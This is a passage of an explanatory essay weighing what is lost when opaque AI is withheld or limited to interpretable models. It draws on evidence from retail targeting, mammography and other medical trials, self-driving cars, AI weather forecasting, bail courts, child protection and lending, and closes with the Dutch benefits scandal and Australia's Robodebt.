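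The true loss may be smaller, since with longer sentences the difference from the neural network was no longer statistically significant. The sentence also earned slightly more than two other opaque or complex methods that Zhang tried, though those differences weren't significant either. When Zhang instead trained a neural network first and then looked for the sentence that best matched it, the profit was only $2.59, so a firm that has to use a simple rule should fit it directly to the data.

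The two best rules chose quite different people. Each sent coupons to about 18% of customers, but only 6.3% of customers would have received one under both. Models with similar results can treat the same person very differently, so the choice of model can matter to individuals even when the accuracy gap is small.

Zhang compares the loss with the risk of a fine under the GDPR. At 23 cents per customer, a firm with 10 million customers would lose $2.3 million a month. If the fine is $20 million and regulators catch one offender in ten, the expected fine is $2 million, and the firm might prefer to break the law. However, this assumes that the law requires a rule as simple as Zhang's sentence. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the CJEU suggested that a company might explain how different data would have changed the result, which is much less demanding. Few coupons would also affect anyone significantly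 enough for Article 22 to apply.

The 23 cents the shop loses is also not necessarily a loss to society. In an interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Zhang said that opaque targeting can benefit consumers when firms compete to offer them better deals, while a monopolist might use it to charge them as much as possible. If such a monopolist were limited to interpretable models, its customers would keep part of the profit it lost.

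### Where the gap is wide

The evidence for a small gap comes almost entirely from tables, where each column means something by itself. The brightness of a single pixel is almost no help in telling whether a photograph shows a tumour. That depends on how thousands of pixels relate to one another, and the same tumour could appear anywhere in the picture. A GAM can't capture this because it adds up the effects of features separately. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* notes more generally that GAMs lose performance when a result depends on many features acting together.

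Rudin accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, but argues that designers can build some forms of interpretability into these systems without losing accuracy. One approach is to classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples. A person can then look at the examples, although a neural network still computes how similar they are to the picture. Whether such a system would pass an interpretable-only rule depends on how much of it a person must be able to follow.

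Language presents the same difficulty, since one word can reverse the meaning of a paragraph. Current language models can hold a conversation, write a long computer program and work through a difficult mathematical proof, and no interpretable model can do any of these. Language models can also write out their reasoning, but the written steps may leave out what determined the answer, so the steps are closer to a post hoc explanation than to the workings of an interpretable model.

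On tasks such as writing programs and proofs, allowing only interpretable models loses nearly all of the opaque system's accuracy. The opportunity cost is smaller, because people could still write the programs and proofs themselves. Similarly, no simple statistical model comes close to the best AI weather forecasts, but forecasters could go back to simulations based on the laws of physics, so the loss is the difference in accuracy between AI and those simulations.

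### From a small gap to a small cost

An interpretable-only rule can substantially reduce accuracy even if benchmarks show no consistent winner between interpretable and opaque models, as long as people can tell which model is better for their task. Suppose the opaque model is 10 points better on one task and 10 points worse on another. The average gap is zero, but without the rule people could use the better model for each task. The rule therefore lowers accuracy by 10 points on the first task and has no effect on the second, an average loss of 5 points.

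Even a tiny gap in accuracy adds up over enough decisions. If a benefits agency makes 10 million decisions a year, a model that is half a percentage point less accurate will get 50,000 more of them wrong.

The most serious problem is probably that benchmarks leave out the data where opaque systems do best. They usually give every model the same finished table. A hospital could use an opaque system to read scans and doctors' notes directly, while an interpretable model could use only the measurements already extracted from them. The two might be equally accurate on the table, even if the opaque system was much better when it could use the scans and notes. People can sometimes close this gap by turning the raw records into useful columns, as Rudin's team did in New York, but this takes skilled work. A language model could create the columns faster, but then the "interpretable" model would depend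 on an opaque one.

Benchmarks can also exaggerate the loss. They don't usually count typing errors or mistakes that staff would have noticed in a simpler model, and they assume people will use the more accurate model. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed 20 finance professionals, who regarded accuracy and legal compliance as essential but said ease of understanding affected whether people trusted and used a system. If loan officers ignore an accurate model because they can't understand it, banning it costs the bank very little.

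The accuracy gap between interpretable models and other models matters only when a rule still allows interpretable ones, which Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't always do. For a climate plan, nobody can measure the gap in the usual way, because there are no past cases with known results to test the plan on. The closest substitute is to run a simple carbon tax and a complex one through the same simulation, but this shows which does better only if the simulation is right.

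## What does withholding AI cost in medicine, driving and weather forecasting?

Opaque AI systems now help read mammograms, drive taxis and forecast the weather. These tasks start from images, sensor readings or atmospheric measurements, which simple interpretable models handle badly, so refusing an opaque system usually means going back to doctors, human drivers or physics simulations. Trials, crash records and daily comparisons of forecasts with the actual weather give a fairly good idea of how much worse those alternatives are. The loss from refusing an opaque system can be large, but some medical tools have made no measurable difference to patients.

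### What makes a field exposed

A restriction costs most when a field makes many decisions and the opaque system would improve each of them a lot. If the decisions are equally important:

yearly loss = decisions a year × average gain per decision × share of decisions the rule affects

Suppose a country's hospitals read 500,000 scans a year, and an opaque AI tool would find one more tumour per 1,000 scans. With a rule that keeps the tool out entirely, hospitals would find 500 fewer tumours a year than they would with the tool. If the rule covers only the fifth of scans that no doctor looks at, they would find 100 fewer. If hospitals can satisfy the rule without changing anything, they would find just as many.

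Using AI improves each decision less where there is a good interpretable substitute, which lenders often have but radiologists don't. Withholding it loses more when a decision is urgent. A better storm forecast is useless after the storm has passed, whereas a bank that wrongly refuses a loan can still grant it a month later.

The size of the loss doesn't depend on how easily people can check the results. If two tools would each save 100 lives a year, banning either means 100 more deaths a year, even if one tool's mistakes show up the next day and the other's take 30 years to appear. But it is much safer to lift the ban on the first tool, because people would soon notice if it did worse than expected and could stop using it.

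### Breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could take over some of this work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading or to reading with AI support. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious findings. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test AI working alone.

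*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results in January 2026. The table combines them with the earlier figures for cancers found, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) includes in its review of AI in diagnosis.

| Result | With AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
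| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers (missed or new cancers that appeared between screenings), per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The increase in cancers found is too large to put down to chance, but the fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. The trial's goal was to show that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. It met that goal, since the plausible range for the change ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

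Screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers (those diagnosed between screenings). Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups probably started with about the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared before the next screening. That screening would have caught some of them, perhaps at a later stage. Others might never have caused harm. Detecting such cancers is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that doesn't help the patient.

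Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and are more often harmless. This is somewhat reassuring, but none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez points out. MASAI was also the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results at the time, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

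### The yearly loss for a national programme

Suppose a national programme screens 1 million women a year, has two radiologists read every mammogram and refuses to use the AI. If its results would match those in Sweden:

cancers found with AI support = 1,000,000 × 6.4 ÷ 1,000 = 6,400

cancers found without it = 1,000,000 × 5.0 ÷ 1,000 = 5,000

yearly loss = 6,400 − 5,000 = 1,400 cancers found at screening

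This number is rough. The trial found 29% more cancers with AI support, but given its margin of error, the true increase could plausibly be from 9% to 51%. If the programme finds 5,000 cancers without AI, it misses about 450 to 2,550 that it would have found with AI.

The programme would also forgo a large saving in labour. Reading each of 1 million women's scans twice takes 2 million readings. A 44% cut would save about 880,000 of them, or nearly 15,000 hours of radiologists' time at a minute each. Specificity was the same in both groups, so there is no sign that false alarms would offset these gains.

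The loss over ten years is probably fewer than 14,000 cancers. If AI support finds a tumour that standard reading would have found two years later, that tumour can't be found again at the next screening. The difference in cancers found would therefore probably shrink after the first round, and the remaining benefit would be earlier treatment for women. How many lives this saves is unknown.

A duty to explain wouldn't necessarily cause any of this loss, and neither would the AI Act's oversight rules, which allow opaque tools. A bigger obstacle would be a requirement for two people to read each mammogram. Many screening programmes have this requirement, including Germany's, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Such a programme could still give both readers AI support and might find many of the extra cancers,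 but it would save much less time for radiologists, who are in short supply.

### Medical tools with smaller benefits or none

A tool can do its job well without helping patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, by Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, reports on the LungIMPACT trial, which tested software that flags abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists can look at them first. The trial covered 93,326 X-rays and 558 lung cancer cases at five English hospital trusts, according to Patient Safety Learning's *AI found to not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*.

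The software cut the median time for a radiologist to report on an X-ray from 47 hours to 34. But patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for a diagnosis, compared with 46 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. University Hospitals Birmingham's *AI driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis* also reports that cancer stage at diagnosis and time to treatment were similar.

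The 13 hours saved are about 1% of a 46-day wait. Most of the delay came later, while patients waited for CT scans and clinic appointments. The health service is supposed to give patients with a suspicious X-ray a CT scan within 72 hours, but a shortage of radiologists makes this hard, according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that AI fails to speed lung cancer diagnosis*. The researchers advised against using AI to reorder the queue in this setting. Banning this use would have made almost no difference to these patients. The trial only tested the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so it doesn't show whether AI could help them notice tumours they would otherwise miss.

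Results in primary care are mixed as well. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a trial in which AI read heart traces for signs of a weak heartbeat. Doctors diagnosed the condition in 2.1% of patients with the tool and 1.6% without it, a difference of five patients per 1,000. In another trial, software searched patients' records for signs of dementia. It didn't increase diagnoses on its own, but combining it with a patient questionnaire raised the diagnosis rate from 12.4% to 15.4%. Banning that software might therefore reduce diagnoses only in clinics that also used the questionnaire.

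The colonoscopy trials in Sánchez's review found a larger effect. Software that points out growths during the examination increased the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The share rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial of 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another of 1,058. But most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer people developed cancer. Finding an extra adenoma therefore matters much less than finding an extra cancer by mammography, and it would make little sense to add the two together.

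Some systems make a diagnosis without a doctor. Sánchez describes one that checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. In a trial of 900 people, with no specialist reviewing the images, it detected 87.2% of those with the disease and cleared 90.7% of those without it. A rule requiring human sign-off would defeat the purpose of such a system. The rule might do little harm in a city with plenty of eye specialists, who could examine the patients themselves, but it would do far more in a region where the alternative is no examination.

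Refusing a tool can also be the right decision. Hospitals were already using one system to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when independent researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, it assigned the higher risk to the one who did only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The argument that medicine is right to tolerate opaque tools depends on tests like this to weed out bad ones, and even a good tool helps only if doctors respond sensibly to its advice.

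### Waiting for nearly perfect cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, calculated the harm from delaying self-driving cars. They compared allowing the cars when they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises their work.

A simplified version of the calculation for a single year is:

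lives saved = road deaths without the cars × share of miles they drive × reduction in deaths per mile

About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars covered 10% of all miles and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would save 370 lives a year. If they covered 80% of miles and were 90% safer, they would save more than 26,000. Most of the benefit therefore comes decades after the cars first go on sale, and delaying their introduction delays that benefit too.

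The full model adds up the lives saved over several decades. It also allows for changes in how much people drive, how safe ordinary cars become, how quickly people buy the new cars and how quickly those cars improve. Kalra and Groves ran it for 500 combinations of these assumptions. One example compares two possible futures:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
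| Safety compared with human drivers at that point | 10% safer | Nearly perfect |
| Year they reach 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this example, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the cars learn from experience. In the early scenario, they become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, partly because so many of them are on the road. Under the stricter policy, developers have only small test fleets, and the cars don't reach buyers until 2040. If companies could learn as much from simulations, waiting would do less harm. Restricting other AI systems that improve through use may likewise keep them from becoming good enough to satisfy the people who restricted them.

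Kalra thought the cars should probably go on sale at some point between the times set by the two policies, rather than as soon as they beat the average driver. She warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry. There was also no accepted way to tell when a car had become 10% safer. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said this had not influenced the work.

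### What the crash data show

There is now a good deal of evidence about real driverless cars, though most of it comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. They had about 182 crashes in which someone was hurt, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. They had about 3 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 95% fewer than the expected 58 or so, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

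Waymo made these calculations itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and anyone can download the data and check the calculations. The company adjusts the human crash rate for the parts of each city where its taxis drive. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people don't report about a third of them to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, so underreporting can't explain the 95% figure.

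The comparison has several limits. It leaves out motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Analysts have also pointed out that the taxis stay on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober person in a new car would be harder to beat. An insurance study cited by the company partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's taxis with recent car models driven by humans. Over 25 million miles, the taxis had 90% fewer injury claims.

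The taxis haven't yet driven far enough to show how many deaths they prevent. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and if roughly 37,000 of them die on the roads in that time, the rate is a little over one death per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over the distance the taxis have covered, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

The injury figures are solid enough to estimate the effect of keeping the taxis out of a similar city. The taxis have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than ordinary driving. If they would replace 10 million miles of ordinary driving a year, keeping them out would mean about 31 more injury crashes annually. The number would be smaller if many passengers would otherwise have taken a train, since the taxis would then add traffic.

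Most limits on driverless cars concern safety. Regulators mainly want to know whether the cars crash, and they don't usually require a company to show why its neural network made the car brake. RAND's calculation therefore counts lives lost by waiting for safer cars. Those deaths would result from requiring explanations only if a regulator kept a car with a good safety record off the road because nobody could explain its decisions.

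### Weather forecasts that anyone can check

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to national weather services. Its traditional model uses equations from physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. On 25 February 2025, ECMWF announced that it had also started issuing forecasts from an AI system, which learns patterns from past weather (ECMWF, 2025). The AI system uses about a thousand times less energy than the traditional model to make a forecast. In July 2025, ECMWF added a version that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time to show the range of possible weather.

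ECMWF did not have to explain how the neural network reached each forecast, probably partly because everyone soon finds out whether a forecast was right. Michalak and Platt (2026) observe in *The Algorithmic Planet* that we can check today's forecast against tomorrow's weather, but can't do the same for many questions about the climate. Another likely reason is that a forecast isn't a decision about a particular person.

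The AI forecasts have errors 5 to 15% lower than the physics model's for most variables, up to 15 days ahead, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. For rain, they give up to a day of extra warning. Without the AI, a farmer or a flood warning centre might have to wait until Wednesday for a rain forecast as good as the one they could have had on Tuesday.

In the same evaluation, the AI was much better than the physics model at predicting where tropical cyclones would go, but it tended to underestimate how strong they would be. Its grid points are 31 km apart, compared with 9 km for the physics model. ECMWF still runs the physics model alongside the AI and regards it as indispensable for fine detail, so forecasters can compare the two.

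Newer systems may overcome the problem with cyclone strength. An abstract quoted in Human Progress' *AI extends lead time for global tropical cyclone forecasts* describes an AI model trained partly on records of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size gave an average of a day or more of extra warning over leading operational models.

### Do AI forecasts fail in record heat?

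A model that learns from past weather might forecast unprecedented weather poorly. Those errors could matter more than its average error, because a record heatwave can kill thousands of people, while a small error on a mild day does little harm.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading AI models with ECMWF's physics model on the weather of 2018 and 2020. The AI models mostly did better on ordinary days but worse on heat, cold and wind that broke the local record for that month. The comparison included more than 160,000 cases of record heat in 2020, though a single heatwave can produce many cases because each grid point was counted separately. The AI models also underestimated record heat by more when the old record fell by a wider margin, as though their temperature predictions were capped.

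Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argued that much of this failure came from how the earlier study compared the models. The AI models it tested give a single number, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or a record 42°C. Such a model will predict 39°C and miss the record, even if it has learned the probabilities perfectly. A single run of a physics model produces one possible outcome, which might be 42°C.

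Wessel and colleagues instead compared models that produce many forecasts, which a forecaster can use to estimate the probability of a record. They tested two such AI models against a physics model on land temperatures throughout 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast from the physics model, compared with 9% to 17% for the better AI model.

They also scored the probabilities by squaring the difference between each forecast and the outcome. If a model gives a 30% chance that a record will be broken, its error is 0.7² = 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.3² = 0.09 if it isn't. For forecasts three days ahead, the better AI model's average error for heat records was 24% lower than the physics model's.

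However, the 24% difference is larger than what forecasters would lose without AI, because they can improve the physics forecasts with a simple statistical formula that corrects for past errors. The formula reduced the error by 14%, so the AI's error was only about 12% lower than that of the corrected forecasts. The corrected forecasts also missed about as few heat records as the AI did, though they predicted too many records overall.

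The October study covers only one year and only temperature, so it doesn't settle the dispute over record cold and wind. Its results also depend on which computer reconstruction of the weather the researchers use to fill the gaps between weather stations. Two widely used reconstructions contained about 623,000 and 796,000 heat records for 2022, but only about 317,000 appeared in both. The AI models clearly did better when tested against one reconstruction, but the results against the other were mixed.

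Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against thermometers at 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better, but by a smaller margin. About half of the stations' heat records were hotter than every AI forecast, compared with 62 to 63% for the physics model. The rarest and most dangerous events are the hardest to check, even in weather forecasting.

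## Do courts, lenders and welfare agencies lose as much?

Courts, lenders and welfare agencies may lose a good deal by keeping AI out of their decisions, but the evidence is weaker than in medicine or weather forecasting. Randomised experiments in child protection and car lending both found gains from algorithms. Neither compared an opaque model with an interpretable one, so they show the loss from banning all algorithms but not from banning only opaque ones. The best-known estimate, from New York's bail courts, depends partly on guesses about what jailed people would have done if judges had released them.

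### Why the gains are hard to establish

In welfare and lending, unlike in weather forecasting, acting on a prediction can change whether it comes true. A social worker who visits a family may prevent the injury she was worried about, and her correct decision then looks like a false alarm in the records. If a borrower is charged a high interest rate because a model rated him as risky, the rate itself may cause him to default. Records of what happened under past decisions are therefore a poor guide to what would happen under different ones.

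People also disagree about the correct answer. A biopsy can usually show whether a lump is cancer, but no test can show whether someone has reoffended, because many crimes are never detected. Arrest records include innocent people and overrepresent those whom the police watch more closely. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses convictions for this reason, although this misses crimes that never led to one. Whether an algorithm looks fair or biased could depend on which measure researchers use.

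People can disagree about the purpose of a decision as much as about its outcome. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, by the economist Diane Coyle, points out that many policies are compromises between people with different aims. People who disagree about whether the justice system should punish or rehabilitate can still agree on sentencing guidelines. An algorithm needs a precise objective, so somebody has to settle the disagreement about aims that the compromise left open.

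The hardest problem for researchers is that some outcomes are missing. A court learns whether defendants turn up for trial only if it releases them, and a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it gives them a loan. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that outcomes are missing wherever earlier decisions screen people in or out. In the American bail cases examined in *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017), judges released 69% of defendants without bail. They set bail for the other 31%, and more than half of those, about 17% of all defendants, stayed in jail. Nobody knows how many of them would have skipped court.

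### A worked example of missing outcomes

Suppose a city's judges jail 300 of 1,000 defendants and release the other 700, of whom 105 fail to appear in court. An algorithm would also jail 300 people, but it would replace 100 of those the judges jailed with 100 they released.

The court's records show that 40 of the 100 people the algorithm would have jailed missed their hearings. Jailing them would have cut the total from 105 to 65. But the records show nothing about the 100 people it would have released instead:

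missed hearings with the algorithm = 105 − 40 + missed hearings among the 100 newly released

| Share of the newly released who would miss a hearing | Total missed hearings | Change from the judges' 105 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75 | 29% fewer |
| 25% | 90 | 14% fewer |
| 40% | 105 | None |
| 60% | 125 | 19% more |

Researchers can estimate how many jailed defendants would have missed a hearing by looking at released defendants of the same age, with similar charges and criminal records. If 10% of the released group missed a hearing, they assume 10% of the jailed group would have too. This fails if the judges knew something that isn't in the file, such as a defendant saying in court that he planned to leave the state. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that judges probably use such information, and that estimates ignoring it may be badly biased.

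According to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), more sophisticated ways of filling the gap all still rely on assumptions that nobody can verify, and a model behaves differently depending on which method its designers choose.

### The New York bail study

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on several years of New York City arrests. It combined many decision trees, so it was hard to follow how it reached a score. In one simulation, using it to choose whom to jail cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. These gains also came with smaller racial disparities.

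The study's main measure of "crime" is failure to appear in court, because that is the risk New York judges have to predict (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024, *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*). A 24.7% cut in missed hearings is worth having, but much less so than a 24.7% cut in robberies.

Kleinberg and colleagues worked around some of the missing outcomes by comparing lenient and strict judges, since cases reach judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and 130 of them miss a hearing, while a strict judge releases 800 of 1,000 and 100 miss one. The outcomes for all 900 are known because the lenient judge released them. If the algorithm would jail the 100 it ranks as riskiest of those 900, and 50 of them missed a hearing, then 80 of the remaining 800 missed one, compared with 100 of the strict judge's 800.

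The comparison is good evidence that the algorithm is better at picking additional people to jail, but it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released people whom even lenient judges had jailed. The 24.7% and 41.9% figures come from re-ranking everyone, including those people, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from similar defendants whom judges had released. When they assumed that jailed defendants were riskier than they appeared from their records, the gains shrank but did not disappear.

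Later work supports the claim that judges make avoidable mistakes. Courthouse News reports that Rambachan, in another study of New York, estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Rambachan's estimate does not establish how many of the other judges an algorithm could improve on.

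It is much less clear that the algorithm has to be opaque. *Simple rules for complex decisions* found that a short checklist, based on a defendant's age and record of missed court dates, did about as well as a random forest using all the available information. Courts would therefore lose little from a ban on opaque algorithms that still permits the checklist, even if judges on their own do much worse.

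Some algorithms have also failed to help real judges. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes an experiment in Wisconsin that gave a judge a risk score in some cases and withheld it in others. The score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate, and following it automatically would have made them less accurate. Where the score and the judge disagreed, the score's recommendation tended to be harsher. However, this score was a simple points system based on age and nine facts about criminal history, so the result is not evidence against more powerful models.

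*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines the use of risk scores in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also systematically departed from the recommendations, apparently because they had other aims. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment, so a court that had refused to adopt them would have lost little.

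Comparisons with ordinary people are also mixed. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* revisits an experiment by Dressel and Farid, in which 400 online participants read short descriptions of defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend. The participants were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. But when the later researchers stopped giving participants feedback after each case, the algorithms outperformed them by a wider margin. Judges seldom get such prompt feedback, so the later version is probably closer to a real court.

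### A randomised trial in child protection

Child-protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year and can't visit every family. In one Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning and choose roughly 30% of reports to investigate, often after only a few minutes' discussion. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether an algorithm could help them choose. From November 2020 to March 2022, the teams could see its risk score for some families, picked at random. The trial covered 4,681 children.

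The score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted whether a child would enter foster care within two years. A child with a score of 1 had less than a 0.5% chance, and one with a score of 20 had a 48% chance. The workers could ignore the score, but they looked at it in at least 73% of cases.

Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer admissions for injuries, or about 34 fewer per 1,000 children, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 71 fewer to 3 more. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment also fell, and chance alone would produce a change that large only about 5% of the time. The researchers had chosen the six components before the trial, but not how to combine them. All six fell, which makes a real benefit more likely than not.

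The workers investigated no more families than before, and no more of the children with high scores, so they didn't get these results by following the algorithm. Their notes suggest that they spent more time discussing who lived in the household and what had changed recently. The score summarised the family's past contact with the agency but didn't take account of the new allegation. It may have saved the team from piecing together the history, leaving them more attention for the call itself. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

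The law ruled out testing whether the algorithm would have done better alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated a policy of investigating the 30% of children with the highest scores. They faced the same problem as the bail researchers, because nobody knows how a visit would have affected the children whom workers chose not to investigate. Under a range of assumptions, mostly generous to the algorithm, it did no better than the workers who had access to it. It would also have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. Requiring human sign-off therefore probably did not make outcomes worse in this county, but banning the tool might have led to more injuries among children.

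The tool also seemed to reduce one racial disparity. Without it, Black children with below-average scores were about 60 percentage points more likely to face an investigation than other children with such scores. The rates were similar when the tool was used. But only 170 Black children took part in the trial, so this result needs repeating elsewhere. Some American states have held back from using such tools because they feared bias.

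Another worry is that the algorithm might simply learn the agency's habits, including its prejudices, because it predicts foster care placements, which are agency decisions. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan and Benavides Prado found that children flagged by a similar tool in Pennsylvania had a much higher risk of going to hospital with injuries. This suggests that the scores reflect danger to children, though Vaithianathan helped to develop both tools.

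The Colorado model was opaque mainly because of secrecy. It was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors. The designers had considered more complex methods but chose this one because it ran faster. The workers knew what kind of information went in but got no explanation for individual scores. The designers had also agreed with the county not to reveal which of several hundred possible factors the model used. The county could publish the list of factors and keep the same model. It might therefore lose little under a rule that allowed only interpretable models, depending on how many factors a person could be expected to follow.

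### Car loans and people without credit histories

The largest experiment is in lending. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021) studied a big American car lender that randomly assigned each application to its staff or to an automated system. About two million applications led to 140,000 loans.

| Result | Automated system compared with staff |
|---|---|
| Profit per loan | 10.2% higher |
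| Loans that defaulted | 6.8% fewer (1.6 percentage points) |
| Interest rate | 0.44 percentage points higher |

Randomisation solves much of the missing-outcome problem, because the staff and the system received similar applicants and the lender could compare the loans each produced. Profit per loan is still an incomplete measure, because a method can raise it by rejecting more applicants.

Part of the gain came from removing the effect of staff incentives. The lender had stricter terms for loans worth more than 125% of the car's value, and its staff were keen to win business just below that limit. Among loans just below it, the default rate after three years was 8 percentage points lower with the automated system. The staff also did worse on complicated applications, while the system did not, according to the version of *Rise of the Machines* in a management journal. A lender could fix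 the incentive problem without automation, for example by changing how it pays its staff.

Society would lose less from a ban than the lender would, as with the shop's coupons. Borrowers and the lender both gain when fewer loans default, but some of the extra profit came from higher interest rates, which only move money from borrowers to the lender.

Algorithms can also change who gets a loan. In *Invisible Primes*, Di Maggio, Ratnadiwakara and Carmichael examined an online lending platform that considers education and employment as well as credit history. In an early version, they estimated that a traditional model would be 70% more likely to reject an applicant. If the platform turned down 40 of every 100 applicants, for example, the traditional model would turn down 68. The later version of *Invisible Primes* reports that the platform approves 15% to 30% of applicants with low credit scores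 whom traditional models reject, and charges them less. People with short credit histories who are in fact likely to repay benefit most. Carmichael worked for Upstart, a lending platform, which the researchers disclosed when they presented the work.

These borrowers gained mainly because the platform had more information about them, and less because its model was more sophisticated. An interpretable model with the same data might approve many of the same people, so a rule against opaque models would hurt them less than a rule against using the data. In Mexico, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) found that records from a delivery app could predict who would repay among people with no credit history. Using these records could open up credit to people whom banks now ignore, though they might not want a lender to see their delivery orders.

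Lenders can pay to fill in missing outcomes. A bank could approve a random 1% of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of them, but it would learn whether its model was too strict. A court could hardly do the same, because it would have to release a random sample of the defendants it considered most dangerous.

### Failures with and without opaque models

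There have been some well-known disasters as well as these gains. Only one of the three best-known cases involved a model that officials couldn't understand, though people often cite these disasters as reasons to keep opaque AI out of government.

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 after its tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. From 2013, the authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores without being told why they had scored high. Not having Dutch nationality could raise a score, and hiding the reasons for scores made this discrimination harder to spot and challenge.

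But the model only helped choose whom to check. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as failing to pay part of their own contribution, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. Investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare, a step that required no model. An interpretable model would have revealed the use of nationality much sooner, but it would not have reduced the repayments.

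Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic that anyone could follow. From 2015, the government took people's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The government would assume she had earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year, including while on benefits, and tell her to pay money back. It demanded about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people this way, and conceded in 2019 that the method was unlawful.

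A rule allowing only interpretable models would not have stopped Robodebt. Requiring human sign-off might have stopped it if officials had to obtain payslips before demanding money, as staff had often done under the earlier system. The scheme saved labour by making people prove they owed nothing.

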